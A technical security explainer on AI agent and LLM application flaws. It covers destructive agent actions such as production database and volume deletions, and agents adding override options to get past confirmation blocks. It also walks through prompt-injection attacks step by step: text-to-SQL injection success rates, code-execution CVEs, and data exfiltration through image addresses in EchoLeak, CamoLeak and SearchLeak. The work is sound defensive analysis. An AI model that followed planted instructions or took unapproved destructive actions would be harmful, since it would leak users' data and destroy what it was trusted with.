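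Railway now also offers AI tools a connection that leaves no token on disk. The user chooses in a browser which projects the tool can access, and that access expires quickly. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to call, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection in saying that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

In the Supabase case, the developer deliberately gave the agent its permissions. Read-only access would have prevented the loss, but also the repairs the developer wanted. Antipov recommends read-only access by default and a separate test database. The agent could then have tried its repairs on a copy, and the developer could have applied the ones that worked.

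### Whether anyone wants the action

Asking a person is the most direct way to find out which volume the user meant. Neither developer had the chance to answer, because Railway's API did not require confirmation and the Supabase developer had let the agent run commands unsupervised.

A request for approval helps only if the person can understand the consequences. PocketOS's agent identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, from which a reviewer could have learned little. The Supabase command appeared to be only a comparison. A useful approval prompt would have stated that the action would erase 22 tables of live data.

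The number of prompts is another problem. In the live test with 50 warnings in 3,829 actions, a person approving every action would have seen about 76 others for each one that StateMirror flagged. People who have approved dozens of harmless steps may stop reading the prompts, which is known as *approval fatigue*. Madden offers some evidence that even a frank warning can fail. Older versions of Prisma suggested a full reset whenever the database got into a state they could not handle. People accepted and lost their data despite a warning that all of it would be lost, because they trusted the process that had led them there. This is an anecdote from a company promoting its new version, with no figure for how often this happened, and it concerns misplaced trust more than repetition. Still, it supports keeping approval for rare, serious actions and not relying on it alone.

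An agent may also approve its own command. Madden points out that when Prisma blocks an unconfirmed command, the error message can name the option that overrides the block. An agent trying to finish its task may then add that option. Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* introduced a check that detects popular coding agents and blocks them from resetting a database without explicit permission. But a check on the reset command may not cover a comparison command that resets a database as a side effect.

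Crane proposes confirmations that an agent can't complete, for example by text message or email, though email wouldn't work if the agent could read the user's inbox. Prisma 8 takes a more modest step. An agent can still use its override option, but the option approves only the deletions listed in the current plan. Older options approved whatever the command turned out to destroy.

### Whether someone can undo it

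Sandboxes and reversible operations can limit the damage even when every earlier check fails. A reversible operation also gives people time to notice the mistake.

Railway had the right protection for PocketOS, a 48-hour delay on deletions, but did not apply it to its API. Another customer had already lost a volume on 13 April 2026. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the delay applied only to the website and that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the delay to the API. This kind of safeguard belongs in the service that carries out the deletion, so that it covers every route.

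Backups need the same protection. The API call also made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, and Railway now delays deleting backups too. Recovery must be quick to be of much use. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether Railway could restore the data, and customers had been arriving at rental offices that had no record of their bookings.

Some actions can't be undone. A company can restore a deleted database, but it can't reverse the disclosure of a confidential email to a stranger. Irreversible actions need a check before the agent takes them, even if the check slows the agent down.

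### A common place for the checks

A developer who uses several agent products may have to build these checks separately for each one. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is meant to make them portable. BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance* dates the standard's launch to 27 May 2026 and names two people from the security company Zenity among its coordinators. OWASP (2026) announced in September that the standard had been donated to its generative AI security project.

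OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines *hooks*, points at which an agent platform hands control to other software before or after a step. According to BriefGlance's *New Open Standard Aims to Tame Autonomous AI Agents for Enterprise Use*, these steps include receiving input, calling an external tool and executing code. Developers write policies that apply at the hooks, and the standard describes these policies as portable across agent frameworks. The standard has three layers. *Instrument* covers the hooks and policy enforcement, *Trace* records what an agent did, and *Inspect* keeps an inventory of agents and their components. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with a similar purpose and the same abbreviation.

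A hook provides a place to run a check, but someone still has to write the check. A policy could have stopped PocketOS's agent only if it detected a volume deletion inside a shell command and identified the volume as a production one. The platform must also be able to block the action. A roadmap in a copy of the Agent Control Standard repository schedules support for recording actions through two common agent protocols before support for denying or modifying them, which is planned for the third version. Developers who adopt the standard should therefore test that their platform blocks a forbidden call rather than only logging it.

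## Model output run as code, commands or database queries

A harness can correctly approve a tool call and still mishandle the text inside it. After the checks, ordinary code inserts the model's text into a database query, a shell command or a program. Improper output handling occurs if that code skips the validation or encoding that the sink requires. *Validation* checks that the text is of the expected kind, such as an order number with one letter and five digits. *Encoding* rewrites characters that have a special meaning for the sink so that it treats them as plain text.

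Prompt injection concerns what enters the model, while improper output handling concerns what the application does with the model's output. Attackers often combine the two, but each can occur alone. Suppose a seller's note makes a shop's assistant falsely tell customers that refunds have closed, and the browser shows the sentence as plain text. This is prompt injection, but the application handled the output correctly. Improper output handling can also cause failures without an attacker, because an ordinary surname in the model's output can break a badly built query.

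SQL injection through a model fits better under improper output handling than under prompt injection. An injected prompt can affect a database only if the application runs a query based on the model's reply, and the developer can control that step. Singh and colleagues instead match prompt injection with the standard entries for SQL, code and command injection, and improper output handling with those for faulty encoding and unsafe deserialization.

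### A surname with an apostrophe

Suppose the shop's staff can ask the assistant to find a customer by surname. The model picks the surname out of the request, and the lookup function joins it to the rest of a query:

```python
query = "SELECT id, email FROM customers WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
```

This works for Smith. For O'Brien, the database receives:

```sql
SELECT id, email FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
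```

In SQL, single quotes mark where a piece of text starts and ends. If a query contains the surname `'O'Brien'`, the database reads `'O'` as the whole surname, cannot interpret what follows, and returns a syntax error. The model supplied the right name, but part of it ends up outside the quotes, where the database expects commands. Someone who chose those characters on purpose could change what the query does.

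The parameterised version keeps the query and the value apart:

```python
query = "SELECT id, email FROM customers WHERE surname = %s"
cursor.execute(query, (surname,))
```

The marker `%s` reserves a place for a value, and no character in the value can end the quotation. To put this more exactly, let q(x) be the query that the application builds from the model's text *x*, and let S be the structure of a query with its values left blank. Safe handling requires

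S(q(x)) = S(q(y)) for all texts *x* and *y*.

A parameterised query always meets this condition. The joined string fails it for Smith and O'Brien, because the apostrophe in O'Brien makes the second query invalid. Parameters can stand only for values, so if the model also chooses a column to sort by, the application should check that choice against a fixed list of allowed columns.

Other sinks have similar remedies. A program can start another program with a list of separate arguments instead of one line of text for a shell to interpret. A template engine, which fills the blanks in a prepared page, can receive the model's reply as the value for a blank. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes an application that instead gave the engine the reply as the template itself. The engine evaluated any expressions in the reply, so an attacker could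 run commands on the server.

Parameterising a query does not check whether the user is allowed to see the result. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also cite a public report about a chatbot that looked up any order number without checking who owned the order. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, and the person testing the chatbot obtained other customers' email and delivery addresses, which a parameterised query would also have returned.

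### When the application has to run the model's text

Some applications are designed to run what the model writes. In *text-to-SQL*, the model writes a database query to answer a user's question in ordinary language. A *code interpreter* runs programs the model writes, for example to draw a chart. Here the model's text is the entire query or program, so q(x) = x, and requiring one structure would allow only one kind of question. Encoding doesn't help either, because it would turn the program into text that doesn't run.

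Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian say parameterised queries are necessary for inserting values but not enough when the model writes the query's structure. The developer has to limit what the query or program can do by restricting its permissions and isolating it.

A tool can need protection against both injected commands and misuse of the program it is meant to run. `aws-mcp-server` lets a model use Amazon's command-line program for managing cloud services. It had a command injection flaw (CVE-2025-5277) that let the model's text add a second, unrelated command. An outsider could exploit this by hiding instructions in a project file that a programmer's coding assistant later read. Passing the arguments separately, without a shell, would confine the tool to Amazon's program. But the model could still request anything the stored credentials allow, such as reading private files in the cloud, so the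 credentials need limits as well.

### Attacks on text-to-SQL

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of SQL injection through a model's prompt. The researchers built a small job-advert website with a chatbot that used LangChain, a popular library for building LLM applications. LangChain prompted GPT-3.5 to write a query, ran it on the database and gave the results to the model so it could answer the user. The chatbot's database account could read and change everything in the database. One version of the chatbot could run only one query per question, while the other, an agent, could run several.

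The researchers ran each of seven attacks 30 times. In the first three, LangChain's standard prompt contained no rule against the request, so the attacker only had to ask. In the next two, the prompt contained a rule against the action, and the attacker got the model to ignore it. In the last two, the attacker planted text in a job advert, and it took effect when another user asked an innocent question.

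| Attack | Success, single query | Success, agent | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 100% | 100% | Restricted permissions |
| Change a user's record | 100% | 100% | Restricted permissions |
| Read a whole table | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloaded data |
| Write to the database despite a ban | 100% | 100% | Restricted permissions |
| Read private data despite a ban | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloaded data |
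| Planted text falsifies an answer | 100% | 60% | Second model |
| Planted text changes a user's record | – | 100% | Restricted permissions, second model |

The restricted account could only read, so the database refused every attempt to write, whatever the model produced. It did not stop the chatbot from reading other users' data. For that, Pedro and colleagues wrote a program that replaces each mention of a sensitive table with a query for the current user's own rows. If user 5 asks for everyone's email address, the database receives:

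```sql
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS users_alias
```

The outer query still selects every address, but the inner query has limited the data to one. Preloading has a similar effect: it puts the user's own data in the context at the start, so the chatbot doesn't need to query it. This uses tokens and becomes impractical for large amounts of data.

Database controls could not prevent the falsified answer, because the planted text made the chatbot say that there were no jobs without running a forbidden query. Only a second model that inspected query results for planted instructions stopped this attack. Pedro and colleagues call that defence best-effort.

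PostgreSQL, the database they used, can restrict access by row, although they also write that permissions work only on whole tables. Restricting access by row is probably safer than using a separate rewriting program, which might overlook some way of naming a table. The application still has to identify the user to the database in a way that the model's SQL cannot change.

The attacks also worked on most of the other models from 2023 that could run the chatbot reliably. GPT-4 was the hardest to attack and required more elaborate prompts, and the researchers could not reproduce the last attack on it. With PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the last attack changed the victim's email address, but the chatbot either revealed the change in its answer or kept repeating the update.

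Newer models are harder to manipulate. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques in 2026 without success, though they did not try to improve the prompts. Some old wordings have stopped working, but it may still be unsafe to give a chatbot a database account that can delete tables, especially since the simplest attacks of 2023 involved no trick.

### Code execution in LangChain and LlamaIndex

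*Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a web application for mathematics. A user types a problem, the model writes code to solve it, and the application runs the code. An attacker can word the problem so that the model writes something else, such as code that encrypts a connected database.

LangChain's mathematics chain passed the model's output to Python, a full programming language, although the task needed only arithmetic (CVE-2023-29374). LangChain later switched to a library that evaluates numerical expressions. Where it is available, this is the best kind of fix, because the replacement can do little besides the task.

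Data analysis has no easy substitute for running model-written code. LlamaIndex, a library for LLM applications, ran model-written Python through the language's `exec` function, which executes any code it receives, without validating the code or isolating it in a sandbox (CVE-2023-39662). LlamaIndex restricted which functions the code could use, but a later record, CVE-2024-3098, describes a way around those restrictions.

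Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, looked for such flaws systematically with a tool called LLMSmith. "RCE" stands for remote code execution, which means running an attacker's code on someone else's machine. LLMSmith works in three stages:

1. It scans a framework's source code for chains of calls that lead from a function app developers use to one that executes code.
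2. It finds applications that appear to use the vulnerable functions, both in public code repositories and in app markets.
3. It tests those applications with a series of prompts, including some that check whether code really ran, since a model can make up a program's output.

Liu and colleagues found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks. Nineteen allowed code execution, and one allowed reading and writing files. Developers confirmed 17 of the 20, and 13 received CVE identifiers. Of the 51 applications tested, 16 ran the researchers' code and one allowed SQL injection. The researchers had chosen applications that seemed likely to be vulnerable, so this share of a third is not an estimate for LLM applications in general.

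### How common the flaws are

Two surveys of published vulnerabilities suggest that these flaws are a small share of the total. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorted 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects by cause. It traced 11 to model-generated code or commands and five to model-generated database queries, together 3% of the total. Another eight involved other uses of model output, such as web pages and file operations. About two-thirds of the 529 came from huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, so the proportions partly reflect what huntr's researchers chose to look for.

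*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test and counted a flaw only if an attacker needed the model to exploit it. Of 2,888 vulnerabilities linked to 230 AI components, 41 qualified. In 20 of these, the application ran code or expressions from the model, and in seven it ran queries. The other 14 involved tool actions, the display of output, and the software that interprets output. One of these 14 (CVE-2025-9141) was in vLLM, a program for running models, where the sink was vLLM's own parser for tool calls.

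Ma and colleagues found that 51.2% of the 41 flaws were rated critical in severity, a far higher share than in their comparison groups. This probably has more to do with where the output is sent than with the models, because almost half of the flaws let an attacker run code, which normally earns a high rating in any software.

The surveys also separate these flaws from ones that only look similar. Wang and colleagues found 28 vulnerabilities in how software loads model files, some formats of which can carry executable code. An attacker who supplies such a file can take over the computer before the model produces any output. This is a conventional flaw in AI software that better handling of model output wouldn't prevent.

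### Why filtering the model's text is a weak fix

Searching the model's text for dangerous words is a poor way to repair a query flaw. Ma and colleagues describe a case in LlamaIndex (CVE-2024-12911) that shows why. The library ran model-written SQL on SQLite, a small database program that can attach extra database files. A hostile query could use this feature to create files anywhere the application had permission to write.

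When the researchers asked an AI agent to fix the flaw, it added a filter for forbidden keywords. The filter also rejected harmless queries, such as ones with a column named "attach". LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's *authorizer*, a function that SQLite calls to allow or deny each operation a query would perform. It can block attaching a file while allowing ordinary reads, however the query is worded.

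This was typical of the repairs that failed. Across 20 combinations of agents and models, the best combination fixed 15 of the 20 flaws involving generated code, but none fixed more than two of the seven involving generated queries. A successful patch had to block several versions of the attack and keep the feature working. Ma and colleagues suggest that code flaws are easier to fix because the dangerous function is usually visible in one place, whereas fixing a query flaw also requires deciding which queries to allow. Stronger models have been released since these tests.

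LangChain's component for Neo4j, a graph database, had a related flaw (CVE-2024-8309). Wang and colleagues explain that a hostile prompt could make the model write queries to steal or alter data. LangChain now requires developers to acknowledge the danger by turning on a setting before they use the component. The setting does not restrict the database account, so developers still have to do that themselves.

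### Saved data that turns into objects

An application often must save what it holds in memory, such as a conversation. *Serialization* converts this into text or bytes, and *deserialization* rebuilds it. Deserialization is risky because it can create active software objects as well as plain data.

LangChain marks its own objects with a special key, `lc`. GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025) explains that the functions for saving data did not escape ordinary data containing this key. When the application loaded the data, LangChain treated it as one of its own objects. As with O'Brien's apostrophe, the data contained characters that mark structure, and nothing escaped them. Such data can come from a model's response, because applications save responses with the rest of a conversation.

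The flaw (CVE-2025-68664) could expose secrets such as passwords stored in the application's environment. An attacker could also create certain LangChain objects that make network requests or change files when created. LangChain already limited loading to its own trusted packages, so the attacker could not create arbitrary objects. Cyata, whose researcher reported the flaw, stresses that it was in LangChain's core, not an optional add-on.

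Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 fix the flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025). According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53461 · Pypi · Langchain-Core*, the saving functions now escape the key, and the loading functions by default accept only a short list of object types, do not load secrets and block one type of template. Escaping removes the error, and the new defaults reduce the damage if a similar error appears elsewhere.

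GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) describes a LangChain flaw reported in May 2026. Older parts of LangChain explicitly overrode the safe default when loading data and allowed every trusted object type, which was more than they needed. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) rates the flaw 8.2 out of 10.

### Agent frameworks in 2026

Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents, has a component that searches stored documents and can filter them, for example by subject. PointGuard AI's *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell (CVE-2026-25592, CVE-2026-26030)* reports that values an attacker could control reached Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code. In a harmless demonstration, Microsoft (2026) used a single prompt to open the calculator on the computer running an agent.

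This flaw is closer to the surname example than to a code interpreter, because a search value should be data and the framework could compare it with the stored documents without running it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixes the problem, and a linked change blocks dangerous attribute names in filter expressions. Blocking names is useful while `eval` remains, but the list covers only the attacks its author thought of. GitLab also advises against using this component in production.

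PointGuard AI dates the disclosure to 7 May 2026, when Microsoft published its account. GitLab's advisory had already named the fixed version on 19 February, so developers who follow advisories had more than two months to update before the demonstration appeared.

The other flaw that PointGuard AI describes (CVE-2026-25592) required no generated code. Semantic Kernel exposed an internal function for downloading files to the host computer as a tool, and a hostile prompt could lead the model to call it. No control determined which internal functions a model should be able to use. Version 1.71.0 of the .NET package fixes the flaw.

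Langflow, a tool for building agents and workflows, includes a CSV Agent that answers questions about spreadsheets. NIST's *CVE-2026-27966 Detail* explains that Langflow hardcoded a LangChain setting, `allow_dangerous_code`, to true. This gave the agent a tool for running Python on the server, which an attacker could reach through prompt injection. LangChain lets developers choose the setting's value, but users of Langflow's component could not change it. Version 1.8.0 fixes the flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026) rates 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

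### How much the model matters

In the August 2026 study, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reviewed eight classic web vulnerabilities that an attacker might exploit through a model. They found documented cases of five, including SQL and command injection, and constructed examples of the other three. They then tested one of those three, *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to places the attacker cannot reach.

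Their test application, TicketOracle, answers questions about concerts. Its model has one tool, which fetches any web address it receives. The application's server also runs an administrative service that accepts requests only from the server itself. In four direct attacks, the researchers asked the chatbot to probe a port, read users' records, delete data, or send a request that returned no visible result. In an indirect attack, they planted instructions in a concert review. The table gives the combined results of the four direct attacks, each tried ten times.

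| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded, of 40 | Planted review, ordinary prompt, of 10 | Planted review, stricter prompt, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stricter system prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. It blocked every direct attack on every model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the stricter prompt made the planted review more effective against Llama, but they had also changed the review, adding a false notice that extended the list of addresses. The stronger attack may explain the rise from six to ten.

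The ten trials in each set also took place in a single conversation, so earlier attempts could influence later ones. Claude's refusals became shorter as the attempts went on, which suggests they did. A score of zero or ten out of ten is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from ten separate conversations.

Models differ enough that choosing a more resistant one clearly reduces the risk. But the list of permitted addresses was only text in the prompt, and the tool itself would fetch any address. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply only a concert's identifier and that the application build the address. A planted review could then, at worst, make the chatbot fetch the wrong concert.

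### Isolating generated code

A code interpreter cannot reduce its input to an identifier, so it needs a sandbox. Some sandboxes only restrict the language, for instance by removing certain functions from Python, while the code still runs inside the application. These are fragile because code that cannot call a function by name may still reach it through the links between Python objects and other parts of the running program. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's template example used this method. A separate container or virtual machine is safer because the operating system or virtualisation software enforces the limits, whatever the code contains.

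Isolation also depends on what the developer puts inside the sandbox. If a manager at the shop asks for a chart of last month's refunds, the sandbox could hold a copy of the refund amounts and dates, with no names, passwords or connection to the live database. It could have time and memory limits, and the harness could delete it afterwards so that nothing passes to the next user. Hostile code could then do little beyond spoiling the chart. If the sandbox held the full customer table and had internet access, the same code could send the table to an attacker without escaping the sandbox.

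Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking all outgoing network connections except those to approved destinations. Internal addresses need blocking too, including the cloud provider's metadata service, from which a program on a cloud server can often obtain credentials.

Liu and colleagues wrote that conventional sandboxes are too large for lightweight applications and that strict limits could stop a framework from working properly. Size is a weak reason to run strangers' code on the main server, and an application that can't support a sandbox can leave out code execution. The loss of function is a more serious objection, since a program that must download data or install a package will fail without a network. Developers can approve individual destinations or supply common packages in advance, although each exception gives hostile code another possible way out.

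The harness should also treat the code's output as untrusted, even though it comes from the application's own sandbox. The output returns to the harness as text, and hostile code can print new instructions for the model or markup for the user's browser.

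## Model output shown in browsers, chat windows and terminals

Software that displays a model's reply also acts on what the reply contains. A browser runs scripts it finds in a page. Many chat windows fetch any image a reply mentions, and a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, interprets control characters mixed in with the words as instructions. All of this happens before the user has read anything, on the user's own computer and often under the user's login.

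### Scripts in a reply

A web page mixes text with *tags*, which control how the browser treats the text. One tag makes a word bold, and another contains a script, a small program that the browser runs. In *cross-site scripting* (XSS), an attacker gets a script into a page on someone else's site, and other visitors' browsers run it as if it were the site's own code. The script can usually read whatever the page shows and send requests as the logged-in user. On the online shop's site, it could read a customer's address or place an order.

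Traditionally, the attacker submits the script through a form, such as a product review. With an LLM application, the attacker can instead get the model to write or repeat the script in a reply, which the application inserts into the page. In their August 2026 study of web vulnerabilities, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite DeepSeek's chat website, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked in a 2024 demonstration. A prompt made the model produce a script, the site treated the reply as part of the page, and the script read the token that identified the user's login. An attacker with such a token can often take over the account.

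To harm someone else, the attacker's text has to reach that person's conversation, for example in a document they ask the model to summarise. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian classify the DeepSeek case as *reflected* XSS because the script came back directly in the reply. *Stored* XSS would occur if an application saved the reply and later showed it to another user. In the shop, a seller's note could lead the assistant to put a script in a support ticket. When an employee opened the ticket, the script would run, possibly with permission to issue refunds.

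The standard remedy is *output encoding*, which replaces the characters that begin and end tags with codes for displaying them:

```html
Without encoding:  These boots run <b>small</b>.
With encoding:     These boots run &lt;b&gt;small&lt;/b&gt;.
```

In the first line, the browser shows "small" in bold. In the second, it shows the tags as ordinary characters, and it would do the same with a script tag. The correct encoding depends on where the text goes, because a browser parses text inside a tag or a script differently from text between tags.

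Encoding everything also removes the formatting that makes a long answer readable. Models usually format their replies in *Markdown*, a simple notation for headings, tables, links and images, which the chat window converts into tags. To keep this formatting, an application can use a *sanitiser*, which keeps a short list of harmless tags and discards the rest. This stops scripts, and few users need a chat reply to run a program. But developers often leave images and links on the list.

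Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian looked for ready-made checks in Guardrails AI, a framework for validating model inputs and outputs. They found that most did not fit their web attacks, with the exception of a check for SQL.

### Data that leaves in an image address

A web address can carry data as well as name a page. If a customer searches the shop for boots, the browser may request an address ending in `/search?q=boots`, and the shop's server reads the search term from the part after the question mark. An attacker can exploit this by getting a model to write an address that points to the attacker's server and contains private information from the model's context. The information reaches the attacker only when something requests that address.

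When a reply contains an image, the browser has to contact the server named in the image's address to display it, so any data in the address is sent to that server without any action by the user (Microsoft, 2025). The server can return an invisible picture or none at all. Addresses have limited length, but a password or security code is short enough to fit, and a reply can contain several images.

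A link works the same way, except that the user has to click it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that a researcher found in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using characters that do not appear on screen. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

Browsers offer a second layer of protection against both scripts and images. A *content security policy* (CSP) is a list that a website sends with a page to restrict where the page can load things from. The shop could use this one:

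```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self'; img-src 'self' https://photos.shop.example
```

The browser will then run only script files from the shop's own site, and load images only from there and from the shop's photo server. Even if a sanitiser misses an image with an attacker's address, the browser will not request it. This rule does not affect links, because a click opens a new page and loads nothing into the current one.

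### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a sanitiser, a content security policy and a classifier meant to catch prompt injections, and an attack called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) got past all three. Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can send an employee an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the account of the discoverers, a research team at the company Aim Security. In outline, the attack had four steps:

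1. The attacker sent the employee an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and wrote an answer that included an image, with private data in its address.
4. The browser requested the image from a Microsoft domain that the policy allowed, and a service there passed the request on to the attacker's server.

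Security researchers call this kind of attack *zero-click*, because the victim doesn't have to open a link or a file. The employee still had to ask a question that led Copilot to the email. The researchers wrote the email to match many common subjects, which made this more likely, but Ravia gives no figure for how often it worked. The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including earlier messages and files it had fetched. According to Ravia, no administrator setting would have prevented it.

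According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft deployed the full fix on its own servers in May, and both companies published on 11 June. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, states that customers need to do nothing and that nobody had exploited the flaw. Customers could hardly have confirmed the lack of exploitation, because an attack would have looked like a broken image. Microsoft could check more easily because the requests passed through its own service.

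Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, or high. Both assessments, recorded in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), treat the attack as easy to carry out over a network, with no privileges or user action, and rate the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft, unlike NVD, also judged that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data.

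Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection for concrete data theft from a product in use, and write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical. Willison (2025), a programmer who tracks these flaws, commented on the day of publication that the same pattern had already appeared in a dozen products. The Copilot flaw of 2024, like EchoLeak, started with an email and ended with inbox data in a web address. Ravia makes the narrower and more defensible claim that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious resource or allowed the attacker to take only limited data. Nobody is known to have stolen a customer's data with EchoLeak.

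Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping external emails separate from internal documents in the model's context, and report that Microsoft introduced options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some situations. If software enforces the separation, the model never processes an outsider's instructions alongside the organisation's secrets. The separation is a considerable drawback for an employee who wants Copilot to compare a client's email with an internal contract.

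In July 2025, a month after the disclosure, Microsoft published a general account of its defences. It distinguishes *probabilistic* defences, which make an attack less likely, from *deterministic* ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences and says it has used them to block data theft through Markdown images since Rehberger reported the technique. EchoLeak got past two deterministic defences. The filter for external links did not recognise every way of writing a link, and the content security policy, though enforced correctly, allowed a domain through which the data left.

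### CamoLeak in GitHub Copilot Chat

GitHub's assistant, Copilot Chat, had a similar flaw. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how one of the company's researchers found it in June 2025. The attacker proposed a change to a project and put instructions for Copilot in a hidden comment, an official GitHub feature. When another user opened the proposal and asked Copilot to explain it, Copilot followed the instructions with that user's permissions. The researcher used this to obtain the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from a private project, and in another test made Copilot search a victim's code for cloud credentials.

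GitHub's content security policy allowed images only from domains that GitHub owned. One of those domains hosts Camo, a proxy that fetches outside images so project pages can show them. Camo accepts only addresses that GitHub has cryptographically signed, so an attacker can't send out stolen data by writing it into a new address.

The researcher still got data out without forging a signature. A signature proves that GitHub approved an address earlier, but it does not control which approved addresses the model puts in a reply, and that choice can convey information. Microsoft describes a simple version, in which an attacker learns one bit from whether a model calls a certain tool.

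Legit Security gives the flaw a severity score of 9.6. By 14 August 2025, GitHub had fixed it by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. The details became public on 8 October, according to OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025). The OECD's monitor labels the case an incident, but Legit Security describes only its own demonstrations. Some accounts mistakenly give CamoLeak the identifier CVE-2025-59145, which belongs to malware in an npm package, as CVE Program's *color-name@2.0.1 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025) records.

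### Allowed domains that forward requests

A content security policy checks only the first server that the browser contacts. Let *A* be the set of allowed domains, and let F(d) be the set of servers that domain *d* will contact when a visitor asks it to. Data in an image address can then reach

R = A ∪ ⋃ F(d), taken over all *d* in *A*.

If every allowed domain only stores files, each F(d) is empty and R is the same as A. But if one of them will fetch any address it receives, R is the whole internet, however short the list is. The browser can't detect this, because the second request goes from one server to another.

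Forwarding is a normal function on large websites. A messaging service fetches a page to show a preview, and a search engine fetches a picture to find similar ones. Ravia reproduces Copilot's list of image sources from 2025. It has 29 different entries, and several cover every subdomain of a large service. Establishing what all of those servers can fetch would take a lot of work, and any of them may gain a new feature later.

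Bing was on that list. A year later, the attack on Copilot that stole emails and security codes after one click (CVE-2026-42824) used a Bing image search feature to forward the data. In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026), a researcher at Varonis, recommends treating any allowed domain that fetches URLs for users as a possible way for data to leave. The later attack suggests that in 2025 Microsoft closed the route Aim Security had reported but not every similar one, although the company says it looks for variants of each reported flaw.

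SearchLeak also depended on timing. Chat windows show a reply piece by piece as the model writes it, a process called *streaming*. Copilot made any tags in the reply harmless only once the reply was complete, but by then the browser had already displayed the image and sent the request. Taler advises developers to sanitise the output at the moment of display. Because some tags will be half-finished at that point, the sanitiser may need to hold back a few characters until it can identify them, a delay users would barely notice.

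Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), labels SearchLeak critical, though Microsoft scored it 6.5. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that NVD scored it 7.5. Microsoft had scored EchoLeak higher than NVD did. A difference of one or two points between such flaws is therefore weak evidence of which is more dangerous.

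Researchers have continued to find leaks in Copilot. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported on CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), which used malicious links and planted false entries in Copilot's long-term memory. Microsoft patched it on its servers. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods, together called ReLeak.

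A safer allowlist names individual servers that only return stored files. The application can also avoid taking any addresses from the model. To show a pair of boots in the shop's assistant, the model can supply a product number, and the shop's code can insert the matching photograph from the catalogue. Users then don't see pictures from elsewhere on the web, which a shop can easily do without but a research assistant may need.

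### Removing images and links

Turning off remote images removes the automatic request, so the application no longer has to trust a list of domains. Google does this in Gemini. Checkmarx, a security company, quotes Google as saying that its sanitiser identifies external image addresses and does not display them, so an attack like EchoLeak would not work. Checkmarx also says that Microsoft did not consider another automatic leak, in Copilot Chat, to be a vulnerability and did not commit to fixing it.

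GitHub's users lost all images in Copilot Chat, including harmless diagrams, but this seems a small loss in a tool that mainly discusses code. A developer could restore images by having the application's own server fetch them, but that server would then forward requests as the services in EchoLeak and SearchLeak did.

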